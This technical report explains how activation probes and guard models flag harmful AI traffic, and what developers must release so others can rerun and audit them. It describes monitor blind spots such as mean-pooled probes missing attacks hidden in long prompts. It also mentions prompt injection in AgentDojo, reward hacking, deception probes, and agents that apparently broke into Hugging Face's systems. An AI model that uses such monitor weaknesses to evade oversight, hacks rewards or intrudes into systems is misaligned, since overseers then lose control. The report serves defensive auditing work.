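# Release recipes for learned safety detectors: what to record so that a detector can be rerun and audited

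## How a learned safety detector turns an input into an alarm

A learned safety detector is a classifier that flags unwanted material in an AI system's inputs or outputs, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, a deceptive answer, or an agent's attempt to cheat on its task. Its makers collect harmful and harmless examples, label them, and fit a model that gives the harmful ones higher scores, rather than writing the rule by hand. Companies run these detectors alongside large language models because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not been reliable enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals.

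Many recent detectors are probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model, called its base model, whose own weights stay fixed. The trained part of a probe may be a few thousand numbers in one file, which makes it easy to publish. But that file may not be enough for others to reproduce the alarms, because turning text into an alarm takes several steps, each with its own settings. In this report, "detector" therefore means the trained classifier together with everything needed to turn an input into an alarm or no alarm.

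### From a request to an alarm

Suppose a user types "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", a question about inserting commands into someone else's database. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of the prompts that Google DeepMind's probes should catch. Before the base model receives the sentence, serving software puts it into a chat template, a fixed wrapper of text and markers that separates the operator's instructions from the user's turn and shows where the answer should begin. A tokenizer then splits the whole string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number.

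The base model passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of typically several thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. A token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the same question yields different activations under a different template or different operator instructions. Developers also have to choose which layers the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations of all layers of an Anthropic model into one long vector.

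The simplest probe scores an activation h with a weighted sum, s = w·h + b. Training produces the weights w and the bias b. Some training scripts first rescale each number in h, usually by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation over the training data. In a toy example with three numbers, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the averages are (1.0, 0, 0.5) and the standard deviations are (0.5, 1.0, 0.25), so rescaling gives (2, −1, 0). With w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2) and b = −0.4, the score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.7.

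A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, here 0.67. Someone who loads the same w and b but skips the rescaling gets s = 0.1 and a result of 0.52, with no error message. The 0.67 doesn't mean a 67% chance of harm. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, and they identified uncertain cases by distance from the median score instead of from 0.5.

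The detector scores each token in a request, and a pooling rule combines these scores into one. Suppose a request has five tokens with scores −3, −2, 0.7, 3 and 2, and the detector raises an alarm when the sigmoid of the pooled score is above 0.8. Averaging the scores gives 0.53 after the sigmoid and no alarm. Taking the highest score gives 0.95 and an alarm. A compromise is the exponential moving average, a running value that mixes each new score with the previous running value. If the two have equal weight, the running value starts at zero, and its highest value is used as the pooled score, the result is 0.83, which also raises an alarm.

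The order of operations can also affect whether the detector raises an alarm. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this moving-average probe with the sigmoid applied to each token's score before smoothing. Kramár and colleagues credit that work for the method and use the same smoothing constant, but they smooth the raw scores first and then apply the sigmoid. On the five tokens above, applying the sigmoid first gives 0.77 and no alarm. Both designs are reasonable, but if a release only names an "EMA probe", the reader can't tell which one it uses.

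On real data, the choice of pooling can make two detectors built on the same kind of linear score behave very differently. In the cyber-misuse tests of Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmful passage was a tiny part of the average. The moving-average version missed only 1.73% of them, but it raised false alarms on 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for mean pooling.

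The last two steps are the threshold and the action. The threshold is a single number, which developers usually choose using data held apart from training. A score above it raises an alarm, which may stop the answer, call a human, or send the case to a second classifier. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing. If the score passes the threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) determines whether the exchange is flagged for refusal. During a shadow deployment on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 probe alarms and 500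 refusals, so counting every probe alarm as a refusal would overstate the burden on users about a hundredfold.

### Probes and guard models

The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies the text itself. To build theirs, McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final part of a model, which normally predicts the next token, with a small classification layer and retrained the whole model on labelled examples. One can also skip the training and prompt an ordinary model to classify the text as harmful or not. Both kinds of classifier need only text, so they can screen the traffic of any model, whereas a probe works only on the activations of its own base model.

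In exchange, a probe adds very little computation. The base model already computes its activations to answer the user, and the probe adds little more than one multiplication and one addition per number. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the computation for a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. At two operations per number, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A guard model as small as Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

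The saving in computation depends on reusing what the base model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a probe that appends a question to the prompt, asking whether the input contains harmful biological information, and then reads the activation at the end of that question. The base model has to process the extra tokens, which adds 3% to its computation in their table of overheads, compared with an illustrative 0.1% for the moving-average probe. Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a guard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25%. They also tested a hybrid that retrains a copy of the base model's last layer as a classifier on top of the shared earlier layers. It performed about as well as a guard model with a 25% overhead, while its own illustrative overhead was 4.25%.

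Probes use less compute than guard models and can be about as accurate, depending on the guard model. In the Google tests, the probe that the team selected had a weighted error of 2.64%, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, had 2.04% and the smaller Flash Lite had 3.71%, though the error bars were wide. Probes and guard models also tend to fail on different cases. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a guard model's scores than two guard models' scores did with each other, and that averaging the probe's and guard model's scores worked better than using either alone. This is a good reason to pair them, and it means that many detectors in use contain two trained classifiers, each with its own settings.

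### False alarms, missed cases and AUROC

At a given threshold, a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that do. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

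The table gives invented counts for two detectors, A and B, tested on the same 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful cases. For simplicity, each detector gives each case one of only three scores.

| Score | Harmless cases (same for A and B) | Harmful cases, detector A | Harmful cases, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 83 | 20 |
| Middle | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Low | 890 | 7 | 0 |

Pairing each harmful case with each harmless case gives 100,000 pairs. For detector A, each of the 83 harmful cases with a high score scores higher than 990 harmless cases and ties with 10. Ties count half, so each of these harmful cases gets 995 points. Each of the 10 with a middle score gets 940, and each of the 7 with a low score gets 445. The sum is 95,100, so the AUROC is 0.951. For detector B the sum is 20 × 995 + 80 × 940, which is also 95,100, so its AUROC is the same.

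If only a high score raises an alarm, both detectors have an FPR of 1%, but A catches 83% of the harmful cases and B catches 20%. If a middle score also raises an alarm, the FPR rises to 11% for both, and A catches 93% of the harmful cases while B catches all of them. Detector A is the better choice if an alarm blocks the user. Detector B is the better first filter in front of a guard model, where a false alarm uses only some computation. A buyer cannot tell from AUROC which of the two detectors is being offered.

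Real detectors show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. They conclude that neither probes nor most of their language-model classifiers could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, and they suggest using probes as a first filter at an FPR of 20 to 40%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues regard ordinary AUROC as unreliable at low false-positive rates and instead compute the area on a logarithmic scale between an FPR of 0.1% and 10%. This is an improvement, but it still averages over a range of thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one.

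An FPR is calculated over cases labelled harmless, so it cannot be measured directly on live traffic, which has no labels. The paper defines the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the share of all queries refused, but the company's summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates will be close if nearly all traffic is harmless, but only the first was measured directly.

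### Where such detectors run now

Google's and Anthropic's detectors guard models that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's two-stage system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic estimates that this system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Its first-generation classifiers, which did not use probes, added 23.7% on that traffic.

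OpenAI monitors its own models during training and internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most of OpenAI's internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Press accounts explain the role of probes, based on a description that the company published on 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAI*, an article in the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI, probes form the first of four layers, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. Because the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. That sample is a sensible precaution, since without it nobody downstream would see what the probes miss.

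Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, published probes for reward hacking in September 2026. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure a model is trained on without doing the intended task, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. It also reports that the probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning. These findings come from research, not deployment.

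Goodfire trained probes for the Japanese internet company Rakuten to find personal data in text. Some of these probes take their input from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained encoder that converts the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Running such a probe requires the encoder as well as the probe's weights.

To reproduce a single alarm, a second team would need all of the following:

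- the exact base model, with its tokenizer, chat template and operator's instructions
- the layers and token positions that the probe reads
- the scaling constants, and any encoder between the activations and the probe
- the weights and the bias
- the pooling rule, including its constants and the place of the sigmoid
- the threshold, and the action that follows an alarm
- the same details for any second classifier that shares in the decision

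To judge whether to trust the alarm, the team would also need the labeled training examples and the counts used to calculate the reported FPR and TPR.

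## Why the trained weights alone cannot be audited or rerun

A user who has only a probe's weights can't know how to rescale the activations, and skipping the rescaling can change whether the detector raises an alarm. For example, a probe might read two-number activations with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −0.5, and raise an alarm when the sigmoid of the score is above 0.5. During training, its developers subtracted the averages (1, 2) from every activation and divided the result by the standard deviations (2, 0.5).

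A new request has the activation (2, 2.5). Rescaling gives (0.5, 1), so the score is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. The sigmoid of this score is 0.38, so there is no alarm. Someone who received only w and b would apply them to the raw activation and get 4 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The sigmoid is then 0.73, so the same request raises an alarm although the weights are identical.

Moving the threshold would not fix the copy, because leaving out the rescaling also changes the order of the scores. A request with the activation (1, 1) scores 1.5 with rescaling and 0.5 without it. This request ranks above the one with (2, 2.5) in the original detector but below it in the copy.

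A publisher can avoid this problem by folding the scaling into the weights. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives (1, −2), and the bias becomes −0.5 − (1 − 4) = 2.5. Applied to the raw activation, these give 2 − 5 + 2.5, which is again −0.5. But a user who doesn't know about the folding and rescales the activation first gets 0.5 − 2 + 2.5 = 1.0, the same wrong alarm as before. The release therefore has to state whether the scaling is already folded into its weights.

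Folding also does not store the other settings in the weights. *lmprobe Language Model Probe Library* describes a Python library that lets a developer train a probe on the last token of each prompt and then, when using the probe, score every token and keep the highest score. The developer can change this scoring rule without changing the weights.

### Recomputing, rerunning, retraining and auditing

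People who ask for a "reproducible" detector may have any of four tasks in mind, and each task takes different files.

| Task | Files it takes | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the published metrics | Scores, labels, thresholds, and identifiers that show which scores belong to the same request or task | Wrong arithmetic, or false alarms counted per row when users pay for them per task |
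| Rerun the detector on new inputs | Weights, scaling constants, exact base model and template, layers, pooling rule, threshold, reference inputs with expected scores | A faulty installation, or weak performance on the user's own cases |
| Retrain the detector | Training texts and labels (or stored activations), the split, training code, settings and random seeds | Errors in the data, or processing steps that the paper leaves out |
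| Audit how the developers chose it | A dated record of every layer, pooling rule and threshold that they tried, and of the data that decided between them | Choices made on the test data, or failed attempts that nobody reported |

Recomputing needs the fewest resources of these because it doesn't use a language model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audits activation monitors in four settings and includes a replay that starts from stored scores. The replay first checks each score file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, to make sure that nobody has altered the file. It then recomputes the AUROC, the thresholds, the false- and true-positive rates and the confidence intervals, and compares them with the numbers in the paper.

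One of Gao's settings is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent works with tools and an attacker plants instructions in the tools' results. Gao set a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, but the main activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. Each case covers ten planned attempts at the same task and counts as a false alarm if any harmless attempt scores above the threshold. Outsiders can reproduce the 14 only if the score file shows which attempts belong to which case. From a plain list of scores and labels, they could compute only the rate per attempt.

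Stored scores can also be used to check whether a small change in the rules affects the results. An earlier version of Gao's replay treated a score exactly equal to the threshold as an alarm, and the final version does not. Gao could show that this change made no difference to the reported results, because no test score in them equaled its threshold.

But a replay carries over any mistake that developers made before storing the scores. Gao calls the artifact's reproducibility "score-level rather than end-to-end" because the artifact does not regenerate the agents' behaviour and activations or retrain a probe. Mistakes in these earlier steps do happen. In November 2026, Mitra added a note to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported, and nobody could have found those errors by inspecting the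 probe's weights.

To rerun a detector, a user needs its complete configuration and reference inputs with expected scores to check the installation. If the developers of the toy probe had shipped the request with the activation (2, 2.5) and its expected score of 0.38, a user who forgot the rescaling would have seen 0.73 and known that something was wrong. One reference input is not enough. A request with the activation (1, 2), for example, scores −0.5 with or without rescaling, so it would not have revealed the mistake. A useful set contains inputs of different lengths and scores, so that it also reveals errors in pooling.

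The developers should also say how closely the scores have to agree. A language model can produce slightly different numbers when it processes the same input twice, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies whether probes are robust to these differences. Without a stated tolerance, a user who gets 0.39 instead of 0.38 can't tell whether the cause is harmless rounding or a wrong setting.

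Outsiders could not rerun a detector on a closed model even if they had its complete configuration. Users of Gemini and Claude receive text, not activations, so they could not use the weights of Google's or Anthropic's probes. Outsiders could still recompute metrics from published scores, or an auditor could be allowed to run the detector on the company's premises.

A detector can be retrained from stored activations or from the original texts. With stored activations, nobody has to load the base model again. The lmprobe library lets a developer upload them once, so that others can download a single layer and train their own probes on it. Retraining from stored activations tests the training step but not the extraction before it. If the developers used the wrong chat template or read the wrong layer, every probe trained on their activations has the same fault.

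*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, can be audited and rerun only partly from its release. Readers can recompute the AUROC and the counts of correct and wrong alarms from the released scores, labels, thresholds and decisions. They can also refit some of the probes from the released activation arrays, which come without the texts. The researchers withheld the sensitive requests, so outsiders cannot repeat the original extraction of activations. They also withheld other stored activations needed to fully refit the reference methods. They warn that even the released arrays carry some risk of letting someone reconstruct the texts.

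Retraining from the texts is the more complete test, but it depends on details that are easy to lose. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, the dataset lists point to fixed revisions, so later corrections to a public dataset can't change the data unnoticed. Each row's content determines whether it goes into the training or the test set, so reordering the file doesn't change the split. All runs use the same random seed and the deterministic algorithms in PyTorch, the training software. The researchers promise to release the code for extraction, training and analysis.

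Someone who retrains a detector and gets a different result needs both the paper's description and the code to find out which is wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility in machine learning, points out that the two often differ, that public code sometimes lacks processing steps behind the reported results, and that code can contain methodological mistakes that a reader of the paper would never see.

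### Why weights don't show how developers chose them

Suppose a team trains one probe for each of a model's 32 layers and publishes the best. The probe's result on the test data is a fair estimate of how well it works if the team chose it using validation data, but is probably too good if the team chose it using the test data. Either way, the published file is a list of weights for one layer, so readers can't tell from it which data the team used.

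If all 32 probes had a true AUROC of 0.80, a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases would measure each AUROC with a standard error of about 0.03. If the 32 errors were independent, the highest measurement would average about 0.86, which is 0.06 above the true value. In practice the layers are tested on the same cases, so their errors are partly shared and the inflation is smaller. Rerunning the detector on that test set would not reveal the inflation, because it would give the same inflated number.

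This mistake is easy to make. An example in the lmprobe documentation trains a probe on every layer, then finds the best one by passing the test prompts and their labels to the selection function. This is fine as a demonstration, but a developer who copied it and reported the winning layer's accuracy on the same prompts would have used the test data both to choose the layer and to evaluate it, and nobody could tell from the saved probe.

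The same goes for the threshold and the pooling rule. Auditing these choices therefore requires developers to record them as they make them. In work on AgentDojo, for example, Gao fixed the layer, the pooling, the prompt templates and the rule for the threshold before looking at any test results, ran the test set once, and kept the attempts that failed for technical reasons. A separate ledger lists rejected experiments and those with negative results.

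Gao declared in advance that the last-token monitor was the main analysis and that a monitor averaging activations over the whole request was secondary. The last-token monitor had an AUROC of 0.80 per case. The averaging monitor reached 0.92 when scored per attempt, the highest in that setting, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Without that declaration, someone could have published the averaging monitor with 0.92 as the headline result, and readers would have found no reason in its weights to doubt it.

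Gao labels the analyses in two other settings, the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues and a dataset for predicting refusals, retrospective because earlier results had already been inspected. For the refusal data, Gao also checked the split that others had published and found 207 of the 969 test requests in the official training set. The overlap did not inflate the monitor's score. The version that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.935 on all test requests and 0.943 on the 762 unseen ones. Checking this required the identities of the requests, which the weights also don't contain.

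A record of choices has limits as evidence. A hash can prove that a file hasn't changed since publication, but not that the developers hadn't already looked at the test data, and a ledger can be incomplete. Results on test data that the developers have never seen are stronger evidence of how well a detector works. The record is still necessary to explain why an old result was too high.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to audit AI models, varying how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals when estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input. The audits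 were simulations, two of them on small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to detectors. Still, the results support the view that no single set of files is right for every audit.

Auditors may get little access in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An auditor who gets a probe's weights but no access to its base model would be in a worse position, because they could not run the probe.

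### What existing documentation covers

The model card, which dates from 2018, is the most familiar format for describing a trained model. It covers intended uses, training and evaluation data, measured performance, and decision thresholds. Developers can add other details, but the format has no set places for the layer that a probe reads, its pooling rule, or the exact revision of a second model that the probe depends on.

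Other formats describe evaluations. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal for audit cards, which would record what kind of access the evaluators had. Gao discusses Evaluation Cards, a 2026 proposal by Ghosh and colleagues that combines information about the benchmark, run and model in one record. Gao also mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. All of these could include a detector, but none was made for one.

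Gao's own proposal, the Operational Validity Contract, is specific to activation monitors. It has eight fields:

- **Target:** what the alarm is about. For AgentDojo, this is whether the agent carries out the planted instruction.
- **Observability:** what a detector without access to activations could have seen at the same moment.
- **Identity:** the unit that must not appear in both the training and the test data, such as a user's task.
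- **Timing:** when the detector takes its score. In AgentDojo it does so at the agent's first request after the planted text arrives.
- **Unit:** the request, task or series of attempts on which a false alarm costs something.
- **Comparator:** the text-based baseline, with the data and computation it may use.
- **Calibration:** the separate data and the rule that set the threshold.
- **Cost:** delay, memory, human review and the losses from stopping an agent.

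These fields define what a published result means. For example, a false-positive rate of 5% per attempt is different from one of 5% per task, and a reader can't compare two detectors without knowing which applies to each. The contract is less useful for installing a detector, because two copies of the toy probe could have the same entries in all eight fields even if only one included the rescaling. A release also needs software details such as the benchmark version, the layer and the number format, which Gao lists separately.

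### Four releases compared

The releases in the table have different purposes, so a missing item isn't always a fault. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a Hugging Face repository, offers trained probes for use. These probes classify text as safe or unsafe and were trained on the activations of several small open models. The other three releases accompany research papers and are meant to let readers check results. The entries for *Same Probe, Different Numbers* include material that its researchers have promised to publish.

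| Item | *LLM Guardrails Probing* | *The Entanglement Wall* | Gao | *Same Probe, Different Numbers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | None listed; summary metrics only | Scores, labels, thresholds and decisions | Stored scores with case identities | Metrics for each row promised |
| Material for retraining | Texts and labels for each sample | Activation arrays for some probes; sensitive texts withheld | Replay does no retraining | Public datasets at fixed revisions; training code promised |
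| Trained probe | Saved classifier for the best layer | Some probes can be refitted | Not used in the replay | Can be retrained with the promised code |
| Record of choices | Cross-validation results for every layer | Fixed protocols and configurations | Settings fixed before the AgentDojo test; ledger of failed attempts | Stated layers, positions, settings and seed |

*LLM Guardrails Probing* is the only one of the four whose description lists a ready-made classifier file. It also chooses each layer well, using cross-validation on the training data (repeatedly training on four fifths of the examples and testing on the remaining fifth). It then measures the chosen probe on a separate test set and publishes the results for every layer. But the description doesn't state a pooling rule, scaling constants, a threshold or the revisions of the base models, and these omissions could easily cause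 problems for a user.

For example, the list gives google/gemma-3-4b-pt as the base model for two sets of probes, one marked "instruct" and the other "base". Google uses "pt" for pretrained models, so the "instruct" entry is probably a mistake. The two sets aren't interchangeable, since the best layer is 16 for one and 34 for the other. A user who trusted the list could feed one model's activations to a probe trained on the other's, and would get plausible-looking scores with no error message.

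The repository also has two entries for the same Qwen model, "qwen3-4B-base" and "qwen3-base-4B". Their best layers are 36 and 26, respectively. On a Russian test set, their PR-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, is 0.746 and 0.851, respectively. The two runs must have differed in some way, perhaps in the pooling or text preparation, but the description omits the difference. A user who chooses the better probe therefore can't be sure of running it under the conditions that produced its higher score.

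Stored scores would also help explain why the probe on Gemma 2 2B does worse in Russian than in English. Its PR-AUC falls only from 0.932 in English to 0.886 in Russian, while macro F1, which depends on the threshold, falls from 0.806 to 0.460. The developers conclude that probes trained on English don't generalise well to Russian. They may be right, but the smaller drop in PR-AUC suggests that the ranking partly survives and that the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. If so, a new threshold for Russian might fix much of the problem, and anyone with the scores could check this in a few minutes. Without them, an outsider has to run the base model on the Russian texts and guess the missing settings.

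Readers can thoroughly check the metrics reported in *The Entanglement Wall* and Gao's artifact, but neither package is meant as a ready-to-install detector. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* would provide the most complete route from data to results if the researchers publish everything they list.

### When weights, a configuration and a card are enough

A company that only wants to run a fixed detector may not need most of this material. If it already serves the right version of an open model and wants a cheap first filter, it needs the weights, the full configuration, a set of reference inputs and a card describing the detector's purpose. It can then label a sample of its own traffic, set its own threshold and measure how often the detector is right.

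This is a strong objection, because the company would learn more about its own traffic from its own test than from the developers' report. Choices the developers made on their test data also don't affect the company's test. Gao's AgentDojo result suggests that users should run such a test in any case, since a threshold meant for 10% false alarms produced nearly twice as many on new tasks, even though the model, code and threshold were unchanged. A user could not have learned the new rate from the training data.

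The smaller package is enough as long as the base model and its settings don't change, the reference inputs give the expected scores, and the user has enough labelled cases of its own. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. Most companies have enough harmless traffic to measure false alarms, but few have more than a handful of real requests for help with something like a biological weapon, so they can't measure how many the detector would miss. They depend on the developers' test for the miss rate, so they need to know how the developers built the test set and whether they used it to choose the layer.

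The package is also not enough to repair the detector or verify its published results. If the company moves to a new version of the base model, it may have to retrain the probe, which requires the training data or a good substitute. If the detector keeps flagging harmless questions from nurses or security researchers, someone has to check whether the training examples are mislabeled or lack such questions. And if a regulator or customer wants to verify the published detection rate, the weights the company got from someone else are not enough.

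Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold part of the recipe, such as training texts that contain dangerous instructions. They can still publish the scores, the configuration and the record of their choices, and let a trusted outsider retrain the detector under supervision. If they call the detector reproducible, they should say which of the four tasks an outsider can carry out.

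## Training data: versions, labels and splits

To retrain a detector, a second team needs the rows the developers used, with the same labels and the same division into training and test data. Many papers give a dataset's name and a percentage split, which don't identify those rows.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads a model's activations and flags harmful responses as the model writes them, and compares it with an older detector, Kelp. Both were trained on responses from the open model Qwen3-8B to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, but Kelp's training set had 37,934 responses and the new detector's had 11,910. To get the smaller set, the team removed duplicates, kept one response per prompt, and balanced harmful responses, refusals and other safe responses. The description "trained on WildGuard" would fit both sets, even though a performance gap between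 the two detectors could come from this difference in data rather than from their design.

The order of the filters can also change the training set. Suppose two prompts have one harmful and one safe response each, and two other prompts have only one safe response each. A script that first keeps one response per prompt, preferring harmful ones, and then balances the classes ends with two harmful and two safe responses. If the script balances the classes first, it drops two of the four safe responses at random. If the remaining two belong to the same prompts as the harmful ones, keeping one response per prompt then removes them and leaves no safe responses in the training set.

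Some data filters depend on a model. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognise spam email and evaluated them only on emails for which the base model, when asked directly, leaned towards the right answer. This filter suits their aim of testing whether a probe finds information the model already has. But a different base model would leave a different set of emails, and the results don't cover emails that the base model gets wrong.

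A data record should therefore contain:

- the repository and its exact revision
- a hash of each file, so that others can confirm they downloaded the same one
- an identifier for each row that survives sorting and filtering
- the filters in order, with the prompt and version of any model they use and the number of rows left after each step
- the licence

If a team's row count first differs from the record after the third filter, the team knows to look for its mistake there. The licence determines whether developers can include the texts in the release. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested on version 1 of a Kaggle spam text message collection, which anyone may copy under its CC0 licence. If a licence forbids copying, developers can publish the identifiers, hashes and filtering script, and others can fetch the texts themselves.

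### Fixing the split

A shuffle with a fixed seed gives the same result only if the same rows arrive in the same order, so "70/15/15 with seed 42" doesn't fully specify a split. If the dataset's owner adds a single row, most of the others may land in different positions in the shuffled order.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* avoids this problem by splitting the data according to a hash of each row's content. One way to do this is to read the hash as a whole number and use its last two digits. Rows with 00 to 69 go into training, 70 to 84 into validation, and 85 to 99 into the test set. Adding rows later doesn't move the existing ones, though the shares are only approximate. One extra space changes a row's hash, so developers have to record the hash function, the fields it covers and how the text was cleaned before hashing.

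A split that keeps identical rows together can still separate two answers to the same request. If a dataset has two answers to every request, and a script puts 80% of rows into training and 20% into the test set, then each test row has an 80% chance of having its other answer in the training data. With three answers per request, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data is 96%. A probe could then do well on the test by recognising requests from its training data.

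Gao found an overlap of this kind in the refusal-prediction dataset, where 207 of the 969 test requests overlapped with the training data. Of the 207, 52 were in the part of the training data that Gao had set aside for choosing the threshold. The overlap hardly affected the detection rate or the AUROC. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, the combined monitor caught 71.9% of refusals in the whole test set and 70.7% among the unseen requests. A larger classifier that can memorise individual requests might have gained more from the overlap.

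The remedy is to split by the underlying request. The script hashes an identifier for the request instead of the whole row, so that every answer to it lands in the same part. Developers should give paraphrases and translations the same identifier as the original request when they create them, because hashing the text would give each version a different value. Garg and colleagues did something similar for Kelp when they removed every training row whose prompt also appeared in the validation data.

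The right unit for splitting the data depends on what the developers want to claim. Gao wanted to know how a monitor performs on new tasks, so no user task in the AgentDojo experiment appears in more than one split (345 cases for training, 119 for calibration and 119 for testing). Gao also replaced an early marker in the prompts that identified individual cases with one that was the same everywhere, because the text could otherwise have revealed which case it was.

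### Who assigned the labels, and by what definition

Two datasets can define "harmful" differently. Garg and colleagues ran WildGuard, an existing moderation model, on Qwen's responses in two benchmarks. Their published scores imply that it caught about 40% of the responses labelled harmful in the benchmark built from the dataset also called WildGuard, but only about 5% in S-Eval, where it raised no false alarms. The model may be bad at detecting the kinds of harm in S-Eval, or S-Eval may label as harmful many responses that WildGuard's makers would call safe. A reader needs both written definitions of "harmful" to tell which.

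A useful label definition settles borderline cases in advance. After training their detector, Garg and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to describe the patterns the detector had learned and to label each as harmful, benign or neutral. They told the model that a fictional or educational framing doesn't make harmful content benign, and they print their instructions in full. They used these labels only to interpret the detector, but training labels need the same kind of rule. A developer who labelled harmful content as benign when it was framed as fiction would get a different detector from the same texts.

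Labellers also disagree, and percentage agreement can understate how much. Suppose two people label 1,000 requests. Both call 20 of them harmful and 950 harmless, and each calls another 15 harmful that the other calls harmless. They agree on 97% of requests, but on only 20 of the 50 that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Each labeller calls 3.5% of requests harmful, so they would agree by chance on 0.035² + 0.965², or about 93.2%, of requests. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.932)/(1 − 0.932), or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Developers should publish the full counts so that anyone can calculate both percentage agreement and kappa.

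Label errors also limit how low a false-positive rate (FPR) anyone can measure. If 5 in every 1,000 cases labelled harmless are in fact harmful, a perfect detector will appear to have an FPR of 0.5%. An error that large would hide the differences between detectors built for an FPR of 0.1%.

When a model assigns the labels, developers need to record its exact version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the raw answers. A provider may change the model behind a name, so a later team could send the same prompt to the same name and get different labels. Repeating the query gives some idea of how stable the labels are. In the Gemini exercise, three runs used different samples of text for each of 796 patterns. At least two runs produced a clear description for 546 patterns, and the descriptions matched for 422, or 53% of all 796. Naming a pattern is harder than judging one request, so training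 labels may be more stable than these descriptions. But agreement between runs doesn't show that a label is right, since the model can make the same mistake every time.

A fixed rule is easier to reproduce because anyone who applies it gets identical labels. Garg and colleagues, for example, counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This rule would mislabel "I cannot recommend this book enough" as a refusal.

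### The instructions around each example

The text placed around an example can affect a probe more than the example itself. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on pairs of conversations in which the model's reply is the same factual statement, such as one about blue whales. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one conversation and a deceptive person in the other. The label records only which system prompt preceded the reply. A release with the factual statements but not the system prompts would therefore omit the difference that the probe learned.

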